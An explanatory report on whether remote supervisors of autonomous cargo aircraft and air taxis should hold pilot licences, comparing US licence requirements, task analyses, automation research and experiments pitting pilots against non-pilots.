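# Whether remote supervisors of autonomous aircraft need to be licensed pilots

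## What a remote supervisor does and what a pilot licence certifies

A remote supervisor monitors one or more autonomous aircraft from the ground and can intervene by sending commands. The aircraft range from delivery drones to cargo planes and air taxis. Software now handles the controls and follows the route, so the supervisor works with screens and a radio and has a fairly short list of decisions to make. Aviation law, however, developed around pilots in cockpits, and regulators have to decide whether a remote supervisor should hold a pilot licence and, if so, which one.

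Safety is the obvious reason to require a licence, since a supervisor's mistake can bring an aircraft down on people or put it in the path of other traffic. The arguments against requiring one are staffing and cost. In *PAAV Concept Document*, a NASA study of uncrewed regional cargo flights, Hayashi, Idris and colleagues (2022) cite a Boeing forecast that North America will need 130,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2041. They expect regional carriers to suffer most because pilots tend to prefer the major airlines. Annie Cheng, a manager at the air taxi developer Wisk, told Paul Brinkmann of *Aerospace America* in July 2026 that operating costs fall when each aircraft no longer needs its own pilot. That saving comes from having each person supervise several aircraft. A company with three aircraft per supervisor needs roughly a third as many people on watch, even if they are all licensed pilots.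 Dropping the licence requirement would also save some money on training, pay and recruitment.

### One cargo flight from dispatch to landing

In this section's example, a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, carries a ton of parcels between two regional airports. The aircraft type is realistic because, according to NASA, a remote pilot at the company Reliable Robotics directed a Cessna 208 from more than 50 miles away in November 2024, with a safety pilot aboard. The example follows Hayashi and colleagues' concept. They call the person in charge a remote pilot (RP) because that person is legally the pilot, but they expect that with several aircraft to watch, "the RP will be like a system supervisor".

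Before departure, the supervisor plans the route with a dispatcher, who shares legal responsibility for the flight. An uncrewed flight needs a complete route to a particular runway, whereas a crewed flight can leave with gaps in its plan because a controller will fill them later by giving the pilot headings. The uncrewed flight's plan must also include what the aircraft will do if its radio link to the ground fails. A ground crew inspects the aircraft and may start the engine. The supervisor, perhaps hundreds of miles away, takes their report and decides whether the flight can depart.

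The aircraft taxis and takes off automatically. On the runway it accelerates towards V1, the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still have enough runway left. There is so little time to abort a takeoff that a link delay of a fraction of a second may be too long, so Hayashi and colleagues want the automation to fly the takeoff and the human to hold an override. After that, the work is divided as in *Enabling Supervised Flight* (2024), a roadmap from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). Once the takeoff command arrives, the aircraft must be able to control itself and complete the flight safely. The human talks to air traffic control, responds to contingencies and fits the aircraft in among other traffic.

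In cruise, the supervisor may use a keyboard, a mouse and a touch screen instead of a cockpit's yoke and pedals. The displays show nearby traffic and the status of the link to the aircraft and of each automated system. In some ways the supervisor is better informed than a pilot in a cockpit, with wide-area weather and traffic data and a telephone line to controllers or maintenance staff during the flight.

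When a controller tells the aircraft to turn left to avoid other traffic, the supervisor must enter the heading and also amend the plan with a point where the turn starts and a point where the aircraft rejoins its route. Without these, the aircraft would have no defined way back if the link dropped during the turn. If another aircraft comes close, the detect-and-avoid system, the electronic substitute for a pilot's eyes, raises an alert. For traffic with a working transponder, the en-route thresholds are about 35 seconds to closest approach, 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. The supervisor can then command a manoeuvre. Under GAMA's roadmap, the aircraft also has authority to make the last-moment avoidance manoeuvre and return to course by itself, which Hayashi and colleagues favour as a safety net in case the supervisor reacts late or wrongly.

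If the link then fails, the aircraft broadcasts transponder code 7400, which marks a lost link, and keeps to its planned route for a set period so that controllers can clear the way. After that it flies the contingency route filed in advance, which may differ from the original. The supervisor cannot command the aircraft during this time, but can still tell the destination what to expect and agree with controllers on the next step once the link returns.

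For landing, current standards assume a straight-in instrument approach, and the supervisor cannot truthfully report the runway "in sight". If a vehicle is blocking the runway, the aircraft has to go around, and the published procedure may send it to a holding point 10 to 20 nautical miles away. Someone must then decide whether to try again or divert to another airport, and clear the decision with the controller.

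None of this is very hard with one aircraft, but with several the radio alone becomes a problem, because the supervisor may have to listen on different frequencies at once and answer promptly on each. Hayashi and colleagues concede that this may sometimes be impossible. NASA (2025) reports that a government and industry working group also identified routine voice contact with controllers as a potential barrier. In *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report*, Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie (2023) presented 25 such scenarios to 13 pilots, controllers and dispatch staff. The participants expected the main difficulties to be the remote pilot's workload and awareness of each aircraft, and they reduced the number of aircraft per person as the situations grew more complex.

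### The ladder of control

How much piloting remains in the job depends on the level at which the human gives commands. In *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, Williams (2007) classified these levels for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, using an inventory of 15 uncrewed systems from nine manufacturers.

His starting point is that pilots want the aircraft to be at a certain place at a certain time, but rarely command that directly. Moving a conventional yoke sets how quickly a roll builds up. That produces a roll rate, then a bank angle, then a turn rate, then a heading, and the aircraft reaches the place only by holding that heading for long enough. A pilot at the yoke has to put together all five levels below position. Each time the pilot's commands move up a level, software takes over some of that work.

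- With a joystick, the human moves the control surfaces directly or, on a better-behaved version, commands a bank angle and a rate of climb within limits that the software enforces. Williams judged this second kind more effective and saw no need for anything lower on aircraft that never perform aerobatics.
- With heading and altitude commands, the human enters a direction and a height, and the autopilot does the turning and climbing.
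- With waypoints, the human clicks positions on a map and the aircraft flies from one to the next.
- Under supervision, which goes a step beyond Williams's scheme, the aircraft already has its whole route and the human chooses among a few commands such as hold, divert or land. Wisk's four-passenger air taxi has no cockpit at all.

Hand-flying was a shrinking part of the work well before anyone proposed an uncrewed air taxi. In 2007, all 15 systems already offered waypoint control, and those that also allowed direct control of the flight control surfaces used it only for takeoff and landing.

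Higher levels of automation give a person less control, however. Someone who can command only an altitude need not watch the altimeter, but cannot choose how steeply to climb. Williams recounts a 1991 study in which airline crews had to change their route in flight, climb and enter a holding pattern. Crews of the older DC-9 switched easily to flying by hand. Crews of the more automated MD-88 also finished safely, but they took longer, reported a higher workload and talked twice as much while they worked out which level of automation to use. A supervisor whose station offers only the highest level of automation cannot switch to flying by hand, whatever his or her training.

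### Approving, vetoing and watching

Two terms describe how the human and the automation share a decision. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the human to approve it. For example, the software draws a route around a thunderstorm, and the aircraft stays on its old course until the supervisor accepts the new one. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the human stops it. In the same example, the software announces the detour and flies it after 20 seconds unless the supervisor cancels it. Management by exception suits a supervisor with many aircraft because they don't have to respond to each proposal, but a supervisor who isn't paying attention approves every action by default.

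Researchers distinguish two ways attention fails. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, as when a supervisor stops comparing actual fuel with planned fuel after a hundred uneventful flights. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch grows, as when a supervisor spots a faint link warning in the first ten minutes of a shift but misses an identical one in the third hour. Rest breaks may help with the vigilance decrement, but complacency has more to do with how much a person trusts the machine, and it is an open question whether flight training changes that trust.

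### What the licences test

In the United States, a pilot licence is formally called a certificate. The table compares the three main qualifications for flying an aeroplane from on board with the remote pilot certificate for small drones.

| Qualification | Knowledge test | Minimum experience | Flying test | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | Yes | 40 flight hours | Yes | Medical certificate or BasicMed, a simpler alternative |
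| Instrument rating | Yes | 40 hours on instruments and 50 cross-country hours in command | Yes | Medical certificate or BasicMed |
| Commercial pilot | Yes | 250 flight hours | Yes | Second-class medical certificate |
| Remote pilot, small drones | Yes | None | No | Self-assessment |

Most of the 40 hours required for a private pilot licence are spent handling an aircraft in the air. The eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience*, the federal rule for private pilots, requires at least 20 hours with an instructor and 10 alone. The training includes 10 takeoffs and landings at night and three hours of flying by instruments, including practice in radio communication and recovering from unusual attitudes. A simulator can normally replace only two and a half of the 40 hours.

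The instrument rating, an addition to a pilot certificate, permits flight in cloud under instrument flight rules. The requirement, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, covers approach procedures and emergency operations and includes 15 hours with a qualified instructor. This rating overlaps more with the cargo flight above than any other qualification for crewed aircraft does, because Hayashi and colleagues expect such cargo aircraft to fly only under instrument rules at first.

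For the commercial certificate, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025) requires 100 hours in command and a solo or supervised trip of at least 300 nautical miles. Ten of the training hours must be in a more demanding aeroplane. One with a moving map and an autopilot qualifies, but automation is not required. The guide *Commercial Pilot Requirements* also lists a minimum age of 18, a knowledge test and a flying test with an examiner. The experience requirements for these three qualifications include nothing about a lost link, a ground control station or a second aircraft to look after.

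The remote pilot certificate has far lighter requirements. It falls under Part 107, the US rules for drones under 55 pounds, which normally have to stay within the pilot's sight. eCFR's *§ 107.61 Eligibility* sets the minimum age at 16. The rest of that rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires applicants to pass a knowledge test and not to know of any physical or mental condition that would make their flying unsafe. People who already hold a crewed-aircraft licence and are current can take a training course instead of the test. According to the drone lawyers at Rupprecht Law, the test has 60 questions on subjects such as airspace and weather, and the pass mark is 70%. eCFR's *§ 107.65 Aeronautical knowledge recency* requires holders to refresh their knowledge every 24 months.

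Omitting a flying test was a practical compromise. The FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), which deals with flight beyond visual line of sight, explains that drones varied too much for one uniform test and that the agency did not have the examiners to run one. So this certificate is evidence that someone has learned the rules of the air, but not that they can operate a drone, let alone supervise a cargo plane.

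### Four answers to the licensing question

The claim that "supervisors need not be pilots" can mean that they need no crewed-aircraft licence, or that they need no licence at all. At least two other proposals fall between these.

A regulator can require supervisors to hold a crewed-aircraft licence, which for the cargo flight would probably mean a commercial certificate with an instrument rating. This is close to the US starting point for operations outside Part 107, where the FAA notes that operators typically need exemptions from several rules for conventional aircraft, including those on pilot certification. The requirement is meant to ensure airmanship, meaning the handling skill, aviation knowledge, judgement and discipline expected of a competent pilot. Qualifying takes a few hundred hours in the air, many of them spent handling the aircraft in ways that a supervisor's station may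 not allow.

Another option is to require a remote pilot licence, which the state issues for uncrewed flight without requiring any flying on board. What the licence covers can vary greatly. Examples include the Part 107 certificate and an international remote pilot licence for larger aircraft.

A state could also create a licence for the supervising job itself. It might test the skills the cargo flight required: amending a route so that it still works if the link is lost, keeping track of automation modes, and handling two emergencies at once. GAMA says in a footnote that such licences still need to be defined, and for now it uses "remote supervisor" to mean a remote pilot, so even the terms are unsettled. Hayashi and colleagues expect training and licensing for remote pilots to differ from those for crewed aircraft, and ideally to be less intensive. They also suggest working out the requirements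 together with the design of the control station. That is sensible, but it makes a general licence harder to write, because a supervisor who is competent at one company's station may not be at another's.

Finally, the regulator can let the employer qualify its staff. The FAA proposes this for low-altitude drones in Part 108, under which a "flight coordinator" would oversee aircraft in flight without a pilot certificate. Responsibility would shift from the individual to the company, which would have to make sure that its staff had suitable training and would answer for unsafe outcomes. The FAA reasons that the aircraft and operations differ too much for one central test. An employer's training can still be extensive. *Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes the extensive theoretical and practical training that NASA's Langley Research Center built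 for its own remote operators. A cautious company could also choose to hire only commercial pilots, even if the state didn't require it.

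## Arguments from theory and from analysis of the task

Any safety benefit from hiring commercial pilots depends on how much of their training a supervisor still uses. The first organisations that had to choose did not work that out. Weeks (2000), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, asked why the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps let enlisted staff with no flying experience control their drones, while the Air Force accepted only pilots, or navigators with a commercial licence and an instrument rating. He traced the difference to airspace rules. The FAA treats drones as aircraft, so operators needed the right rating for the airspace, and the Air Force's Predator routinely flew high enough to require an instrument rating. Weeks quotes an author who found in 1975 that opinions on who should operate drones ranged "anywhere from the man off the street to a highly qualified pilot".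 He did not expect his explanation to end the controversy, and he called for research into the skills the job needs.

### Six parts of airmanship

Whether a supervisor needs airmanship has no yes-or-no answer, because the term covers handling skill, knowledge of weather and airspace, radio communication, scanning of instruments, judgement under pressure, and professional discipline. A supervisor without manual controls uses only some of these, and only some of them are hard to learn on the ground.

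Handling skill is useless at a station without manual controls. Even for drones that people fly by hand, a crewed-aircraft licence may be an indirect way to acquire it. Results from a US Army study by Barnes and colleagues (2000) suggested that operators should learn the motor skills for drones independently of those for crewed aircraft. The study is described in *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)* (Torrence, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), an FAA review of 88 works on what drone pilots need to know and do. An examiner can also test drone handling directly. The National Academies have published a field examination in which a proctor assesses how well a remote pilot operates a drone.

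Supervisors need to know about weather and airspace as much as pilots do, because somebody has to judge whether a forecast of ice rules out a route. In a 2016 review summarised by Torrence and colleagues, Carretta, Rose and Bruskiewicz found that crewed and uncrewed aircraft had similar knowledge requirements, even where the skills differed slightly. Pilots already learn much of this from books and classes, so supervisors could probably learn it without flying.

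Radio communication may matter more on the ground than in a cockpit, since one supervisor may speak for several aircraft. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025), a contractor's account of a working-group meeting, mentions research that points to communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, as the factor to watch. Comstock and colleagues surveyed crewed-aircraft pilots, controllers and drone pilots for NASA in 2014. According to Torrence and colleagues, the survey found that drone pilots must communicate with controllers as effectively as other pilots do, so that everyone on the frequency can follow what is happening. Controllers learn the same phraseology without a pilot licence. Flying gives practice in talking while busy, but so can a simulator with a live instructor on the radio.

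A pilot flying on instruments checks speed, attitude and altitude in a practised cycle. A supervisor checks link strength, the mode of the automation and fuel against plan, then does the same for the next aircraft. The habit of checking one reading against another probably carries over from the cockpit, but the order and timing of the scan don't, and a simulator can teach those.

Most of the disagreement is about judgement under pressure, which a supervisor needs when, for example, one aircraft's runway is blocked while another is low on fuel. Simulators can reproduce that situation, but nobody in a simulator is in danger, and people who favour pilots think that having been responsible for one's own life in the air changes how a person makes decisions. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) reported an Air Force study in which experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted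 operators with no flight training. The comparison is reliable only if the two groups had similar aircraft and missions, but it does count against assuming that flight experience guarantees good judgement.

Professional discipline means running the whole checklist even on the hundredth uneventful flight, and admitting one's mistakes. Supervisors need this discipline. Flight schools instil it, but so do control rooms in other industries. Companies can also write some of it into procedures. The research alliance ASSURE (2021) recommended four pilot procedures and 46 operational ones as a minimum for larger fixed-wing drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

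### What practitioners say the job requires

Task analysis can check this kind of armchair sorting. An analyst breaks a job into tasks and asks people who know the work to rate the attributes it requires. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014) compares two such analyses for the US Navy, one covering drone pilots and the other student naval aviators in primary training. Raters scored each attribute from 1 to 5, and an average above 4 counted as important. By that measure, 42 of the 67 attributes for drone pilots were important, as were 67 of the 89 for student aviators. The two lists had 38 attributes in common.

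Although 90% of the attributes that matter in a drone pilot also matter in a naval aviator, this is a weak reason to hire aviators, because people can acquire the top-ranked attributes without flying. Dependability came top for drone pilots, followed by oral comprehension, accountability, self-discipline, oral expression and obeying rules. Flight training may strengthen these qualities, but it isn't the only way to develop them. The attributes that dropped off the list for drone pilots were the ones most specific to flying, such as hand-eye coordination, depth perception and control precision. Navigation and spatial orientation, which scored 4.68 for student aviators, also dropped off. That surprised Pagan and colleagues, who suggest that drone pilots work from flat maps and sensor displays instead of cues from their surroundings.

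Four attributes were important only for drone pilots: written expression, technical troubleshooting, interpersonal skills and organisation. Pagan and colleagues link troubleshooting to automation that handles many emergencies and leaves the human to work out what went wrong. Handling emergencies still scored 4.57 for drone pilots, compared with 4.92 for the students.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The aviators' analysis left out aviation knowledge because it was designed to select trainees who would learn that later, so the overlap can't show whether a supervisor needs what ground school teaches. The drone ratings are averages across very different aircraft, from the hand-launched, 4.2-pound Raven to a surveillance aircraft that flies at up to 65,000 feet. Pagan and colleagues also warn that the raters' earlier training may explain some of the differences.

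Torrence and colleagues compiled much longer lists. The knowledge list includes airspace classes, weather, radio procedures, principles of flight, the ground control station, and emergencies such as a lost link or a failed autopilot. The skills range from monitoring instruments and assessing risk to handing an aircraft over to another crew. The abilities include vigilance and working memory, as well as night vision and physical strength, which a supervisor at a desk hardly needs. The lists combine all the requirements found in the literature, for any kind of drone. *Standard Guide for Training for Remote Pilot in Command of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023), from the standards body ASTM, also describes the knowledge, skills and abilities needed for safe operation, as a basis for training courses.

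A licensing authority also has to know how much of each attribute is enough. Torrence and colleagues found that most research names important attributes without setting minimum levels, and they left open whether drone pilots should need experience in crewed aircraft.

### Why a pilot might do better

People who have flown have a mental model of cause and effect in flight that lets them predict what an aircraft will do next. Suppose the cargo Caravan picks up ice in cloud. The autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude, and drag increases. The speed slowly falls, but the altitude on the supervisor's screen doesn't change. A pilot who has flown an aircraft in that state may recognise it from the pitch and airspeed well before an alarm sounds. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, use icing as an example of what an operator may miss when the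 automation does all the flying.

Anticipation matters more when one person supervises several aircraft, because a supervisor who sees trouble coming can deal with it while the other flights are quiet, instead of facing two alarms at once. Major Jack Antedomenico of the US Air Force made a broader claim in Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014), calling the private pilot licence "a necessary foundation" for drone pilots.

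Remote supervisors also need credibility with air traffic control. Controllers rely on whoever answers the radio to know what an instruction demands of the aircraft and to refuse at once if it can't comply, which pilots have learned to do. In the survey by Comstock and colleagues, controllers also wanted drone pilots to be able to navigate by the same radio aids and fixed points as everyone else, because it makes flights more predictable. But controllers hear only the supervisor's replies, so a well-drilled supervisor without a licence could earn the same trust.

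### Why flying might not help

The simplest objection to requiring a pilot's licence is that supervisors don't fly the aircraft manually. Williams (2007) noted in *Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements* that some highly automated aircraft operate normally whether or not a pilot is present. Pagan and colleagues reviewed the Navy's 66-week pilot course and identified formation flying, out-of-control flight and carrier landings as topics unlikely to matter much to drone operators.

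Some of a pilot's habits depend on bodily sensation. In a cockpit, a change in engine sound or a shudder through the seat alerts the pilot to a problem before they look at the instruments. A ground station doesn't provide these cues, so someone who has learned to rely on them may check the instruments too seldom. Aviation Today reported evidence that experienced pilots may need to unlearn their reliance on balance and peripheral vision, especially when landing a drone.

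Another worry is that pilots may find the work boring. Pagan and colleagues point out that aviators, and fighter pilots in particular, tend to be strongly driven to achieve, while drone shifts can consist of hours of waiting with short bursts of activity. This argument applies more to fighter pilots than to airline pilots, who are used to long, quiet cruises.

A supervisor's work may resemble a dispatcher's or a controller's more than a pilot's. Dispatchers follow several flights at once and plan around weather and fuel. Controllers track many aircraft on a screen and resolve conflicts by voice. Pagan and colleagues list selective attention, multitasking and situation monitoring among the attributes of a good controller, but they lacked the ratings to compare controllers with drone pilots. Both occupations have their own licences, which could serve as models. Neither job includes responsibility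 for an aircraft's systems, though, so a controller would still have to learn how to handle faults such as a failing fuel pump.

### Transfer of training

Psychologists use the term "transfer of training" for the effect of old skills on a new task. Transfer is positive when the new task presents familiar cues and the familiar response is still right. For example, an instrument-rated pilot who supervises an approach already knows how to read the chart. Transfer is negative when the cue is familiar but the right response has changed.

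Habits learned in the cockpit could interfere with supervising a cargo aircraft remotely. When a controller tells a pilot to turn left, the pilot sets the new heading and waits for the next instruction. A remote supervisor also has to amend the flight plan in case the link drops, and a trained pilot acting from habit might miss that step. Someone who had never flown would not have this habit to overcome.

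Researchers can measure transfer by comparing how long people take to reach the same standard. In a hypothetical case, non-pilots need 100 hours at the station and private pilots need 80, so transfer is positive, at 20%. But if the pilots spent 40 hours in the air to get their licences, each flight hour saved only half an hour at the station. It would be cheaper to give non-pilots the extra 20 hours unless an hour at the station costs more than twice as much as an hour in the air. To justify requiring flight training, it is therefore not enough to prove that it is useful; it must also provide something that station training can't provide at a reasonable price.

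There is little good evidence of negative transfer. Pagan and colleagues suggest it may explain why the Predator, flown by pilots, had more mishaps involving human factors than the Army's Shadow, flown by enlisted operators. However, the two aircraft differ in many ways besides their crews. Torrence and colleagues treat the risk as mainly affecting motor skills and say it needs more empirical study. If they are right, removing the manual controls removes both a pilot's handling advantage and much of the interference.

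### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known theoretical argument about supervising machines, and it predates all of these studies. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts from the observation that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human operator, who ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

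Monitoring leaves an operator less prepared to take over. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take control. People also recall knowledge readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process, which someone who has to take over in seconds can't do. Yet a takeover is usually needed because something is wrong, and that calls for more skill than normal operation.

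Watching is no easier, because of the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cites research which found that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when little happens. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot does in the icing example. She concludes that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

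Bainbridge's case is a strong argument against minimal training for remote supervisors, even if the aircraft nearly always copes without them. But it doesn't show that they have to train in an aircraft. Part of her case concerns manual skill, which a supervisor without manual controls cannot use. The rest concerns diagnosis and decisions, for which she recommends practice with feedback. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that isn't possible, use a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems instead of set responses.

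Her paper still offers some support for requiring pilots. She doubts that people learn much from theory without practical exercises, which counts against relying on a written test. She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Early supervisors who used to be pilots may likewise have skills that their successors lack, so a company that did well with them could do worse when it hires people who never flew. But if unused skills fade, a licence earned ten years ago is little assurance of current ability. Her argument supports regular practice more clearly than any particular entry requirement.

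### Training, selection or familiar displays

If an experiment finds that pilots supervise better than non-pilots, flight training may have taught them something useful. But people who become pilots may also have been more careful or quicker to learn before their first lesson, and they have had to find the money, pass a medical exam and persist. Or they may do better only because they already recognize the altitude tape and course line, while the non-pilots are still learning to read the display.

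Whether to require a licence depends on the source of any advantage pilots have as remote supervisors. If flying itself teaches the skill, a regulator has reason to require flying experience. If the people who become pilots were already better suited to the work, a licence works as a filter, and an employer could probably find a cheaper one. If pilots do better because they know the displays, non-pilots need a few days' instruction or a better display.

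Selection is a plausible explanation for any advantage pilots have as supervisors. Torrence and colleagues describe work by Barron, Carretta and Rose, who examined three years of performance ratings for drone pilots. Neuroticism and conscientiousness predicted ratings over the whole period. Some aptitudes, such as perceptual speed, were related to ratings in the first year, but none predicted them over all three. Flight schools may attract conscientious people and reject some who are less conscientious, in which case pilots would do well as supervisors even if flying had taught them nothing relevant.

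Small correlational studies can't resolve this. Cuevas and colleagues, whose study the FAA review also summarises, put 18 students from an aeronautical university into two-person drone crews for a simulated port patrol. Experience in crewed aircraft was correlated with better crew coordination. All the students had already chosen aviation, which reduces the selection problem, but those who had flown more may still have been keener.

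A better study would assign flight training at random. It might recruit 360 flight school applicants, divide them into three groups and add 120 people of similar age and education who have never wanted to fly.

| Group | Preparation before the test |
|---|---|
| Applicants who fly | Ground school and 40 hours in a light aircraft |
| Applicants who use a simulator | The same ground school and 40 hours in a simulator with standard aviation displays |
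| Applicants who wait | None |
| People with no interest in flying | None |

Everyone would then train at the supervisor's station to the same standard. Half of each group would use conventional aviation displays, and half would use a layout nobody had used before. If the applicants who flew did better than those who used the simulator, the difference would be due to time in the air. A gap between the waiting applicants and the people with no interest in flying would suggest a selection effect, and a lead that shrank on the new layout would suggest that familiarity with the displays had helped. The researchers would also have to test people who dropped out of flight training, because counting only those who finished would reintroduce the selection effect.

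The groups have to be large because each person can be surprised by a rare failure only once. If 70% of one group and 85% of another catch the failure, a study needs about 120 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it also compares the displays. The flying group alone would need 4,800 flight hours. That may be why researchers usually compare existing pilots with non-pilots, as Williams did in a later FAA experiment. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review of about 100 papers on one person controlling several drones, lists the effects of education and training among the gaps in the research.

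### What each side should expect to see

If those who favor using pilots are right, pilots should have the greatest advantage when a failure is unfamiliar and no checklist fits. They should step in earlier, sometimes before any alarm. They should still outperform non-pilots after thorough training at the station, and when the displays are new to everyone. People who have flown should also do better than people who spent the same hours in a simulator.

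If the sceptics are right, pilots should outperform non-pilots mainly when the task involves hand control or when everyone is new to the station, and this advantage should disappear once non-pilots have had enough practice. Pilots should miss as much as non-pilots on long, quiet watches. Former controllers and dispatchers should do at least as well as pilots when there are many aircraft on the screen. Pilots should also make errors that non-pilots don't when the right response at the station differs from the one in a cockpit.

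## Experiments comparing pilots and non-pilots on control and decision tasks

If pilots are better mainly at hand control, as the sceptics expect, their advantage should shrink as software takes over the flying. Researchers have compared pilots with non-pilots on tasks from landing a simulated drone with a stick to monitoring aircraft that follow their routes automatically. The groups were small and the simulators differed, so the details of each task matter when interpreting the results.

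### Flying by hand

Crews landed the US Air Force's Predator, a propeller-driven surveillance drone, by hand, so flying experience might be expected to help. Aviation Today cites an Air Force Research Laboratory study, probably the 2002 report by Schreiber, Lyon, Martin and Confer on learning to fly a simulated Predator. The study indicated that 150 to 200 hours of flight time were enough for most pilots to learn the stick-and-rudder skills for basic manoeuvres and landings. The magazine also reports that experienced pilots did not significantly outperform less experienced ones on simulated basic tasks.

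Taken literally, that is more flying than a private pilot licence requires but less than a commercial one does. However, the figure concerns only handling skill, and it comes from people who had gained their hours in crewed aircraft, so it doesn't show how quickly a beginner could reach the same standard by practising only in the drone's simulator.

Comparing video game players with pilots helps separate hand control from flying, since many players have practised the first without the second. McKinley and McIntire made this comparison in a 2009 Air Force study, with a journal version in 2011. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) summarise the result in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*. Gamers and professional pilots did not differ significantly, and both did better at aircraft control and landing than a control group with no flying or gaming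 experience.

So people can bring useful control skills to a drone without having flown. It is unclear whether games taught those skills or attracted people who already had them, just as it is unclear whether pilots' skills come from training or selection.

In Williams's later FAA experiment, which also tested responses to failures, pilots using manual controls kept closer to the flight path than non-pilots did. Pilots therefore seem to steer better than people with no relevant practice, as both sides of the licensing argument would expect.

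Automation during training can weaken landing skill. In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (2012), a Colorado State University thesis that used the Air Force's Predator simulator, trainees who had practised with automated support did worse on a new landing test. This result supports Bainbridge's case for practising by hand.

### Keeping clear of other traffic

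A remote pilot who no longer steers may still have to judge how close another aircraft can safely come. Detect-and-avoid alerts help with this, but their thresholds are hard to set near an airport. Aircraft in the traffic pattern, the standard circuit flown around a runway before landing, are supposed to be fairly close together, so a threshold that works in cruise could set off alerts constantly there.

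NASA researchers ran a flight simulation to find out when a detect-and-avoid system should switch from large to small alerting criteria near an airport. They also compared how pilots of crewed aircraft and pilots of uncrewed aircraft operated an uncrewed aircraft. The uncrewed-aircraft pilots were more comfortable with smaller separations from other traffic in the pattern.

People on the ground may accept smaller separations because they are in no danger themselves, or because they have learned to trust the traffic display, which a pilot used to looking out of a window might reasonably doubt. Smaller separations aren't necessarily worse. A remote pilot who insists on a wide gap in a busy pattern will keep breaking off approaches, which creates more work for the controller and new conflicts with other aircraft.

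*Well Clear*, a thesis on how general aviation and commercial pilots perceive drones, used simulator recordings and questionnaires to measure what distance each group considered safe. The recordings showed significant differences between the groups, so holding a licence doesn't give all pilots the same sense of what is too close. If a regulator wants remote supervisors to keep a particular distance, it could specify that distance and train them to keep it.

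Neither study compares pilots with non-pilots, since everyone in both could fly some kind of aircraft. The groups compared also tend to be small. In a related NASA simulation, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project*, 16 pilots had to stay well clear of traffic on three types of approach to Santa Rosa airport. Eight had experience with crewed aircraft and eight with uncrewed aircraft. With groups that small, one or two unusually cautious people could noticeably shift the average.

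### Twenty-one decisions on a cargo flight

Wheatcroft and colleagues tested a task closer to the supervisor's job. They asked 60 people to oversee a simulated civilian cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The participants were 15 professional pilots (airline pilots, military pilots or flying instructors), 15 private pilots, 15 video game players and 15 people with no experience of flying or gaming.

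The flight was a 33-minute video showing the view from a forward camera, a moving map, the six basic flight instruments, and a panel with information such as fuel and the state of communications with air traffic control. Participants read a briefing on the mission and the aircraft and practised on a short flight. They then watched the video on a projector in groups of up to 20, without conferring.

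The video stopped at 21 points, and participants had 45 seconds each time to choose one of three options. These always included leaving the aircraft to its automation and taking over manually. Each of the flight's seven phases, from taxiing to landing, included one low-danger, one medium-danger and one high-danger decision. Two expert drone pilots had agreed on the best answers beforehand. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

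The table gives each group's average results. The last column is the correlation between a person's confidence and whether their answer was right, for the seven high-danger decisions. A value of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean that confidence did not predict accuracy.

| Group | Mean age | Correct, of 21 | Correct at high danger, of 7 | Confidence per decision | Match at high danger |
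|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither background | 39 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −0.10 |
| Video game players | 22 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 0.04 |

Professional pilots got the most decisions right, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If background made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about a quarter of the time. Danger had a clearer effect, lowering the average across all groups from 5.1 correct answers out of seven at low danger to 4.3 at high danger.

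Professional pilots averaged 2.2 more correct decisions than people with neither background. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group averages and their spread, runs from about zero to 4.6, so the study could have missed a large difference. At the top of that range, a professional pilot would get one in five decisions right that an untrained person would get wrong, which would matter a great deal on a real flight. Wheatcroft and colleagues acknowledge that aviation experience may bring a slight advantage and conclude that non-pilots can do the job with suitable information and practice.

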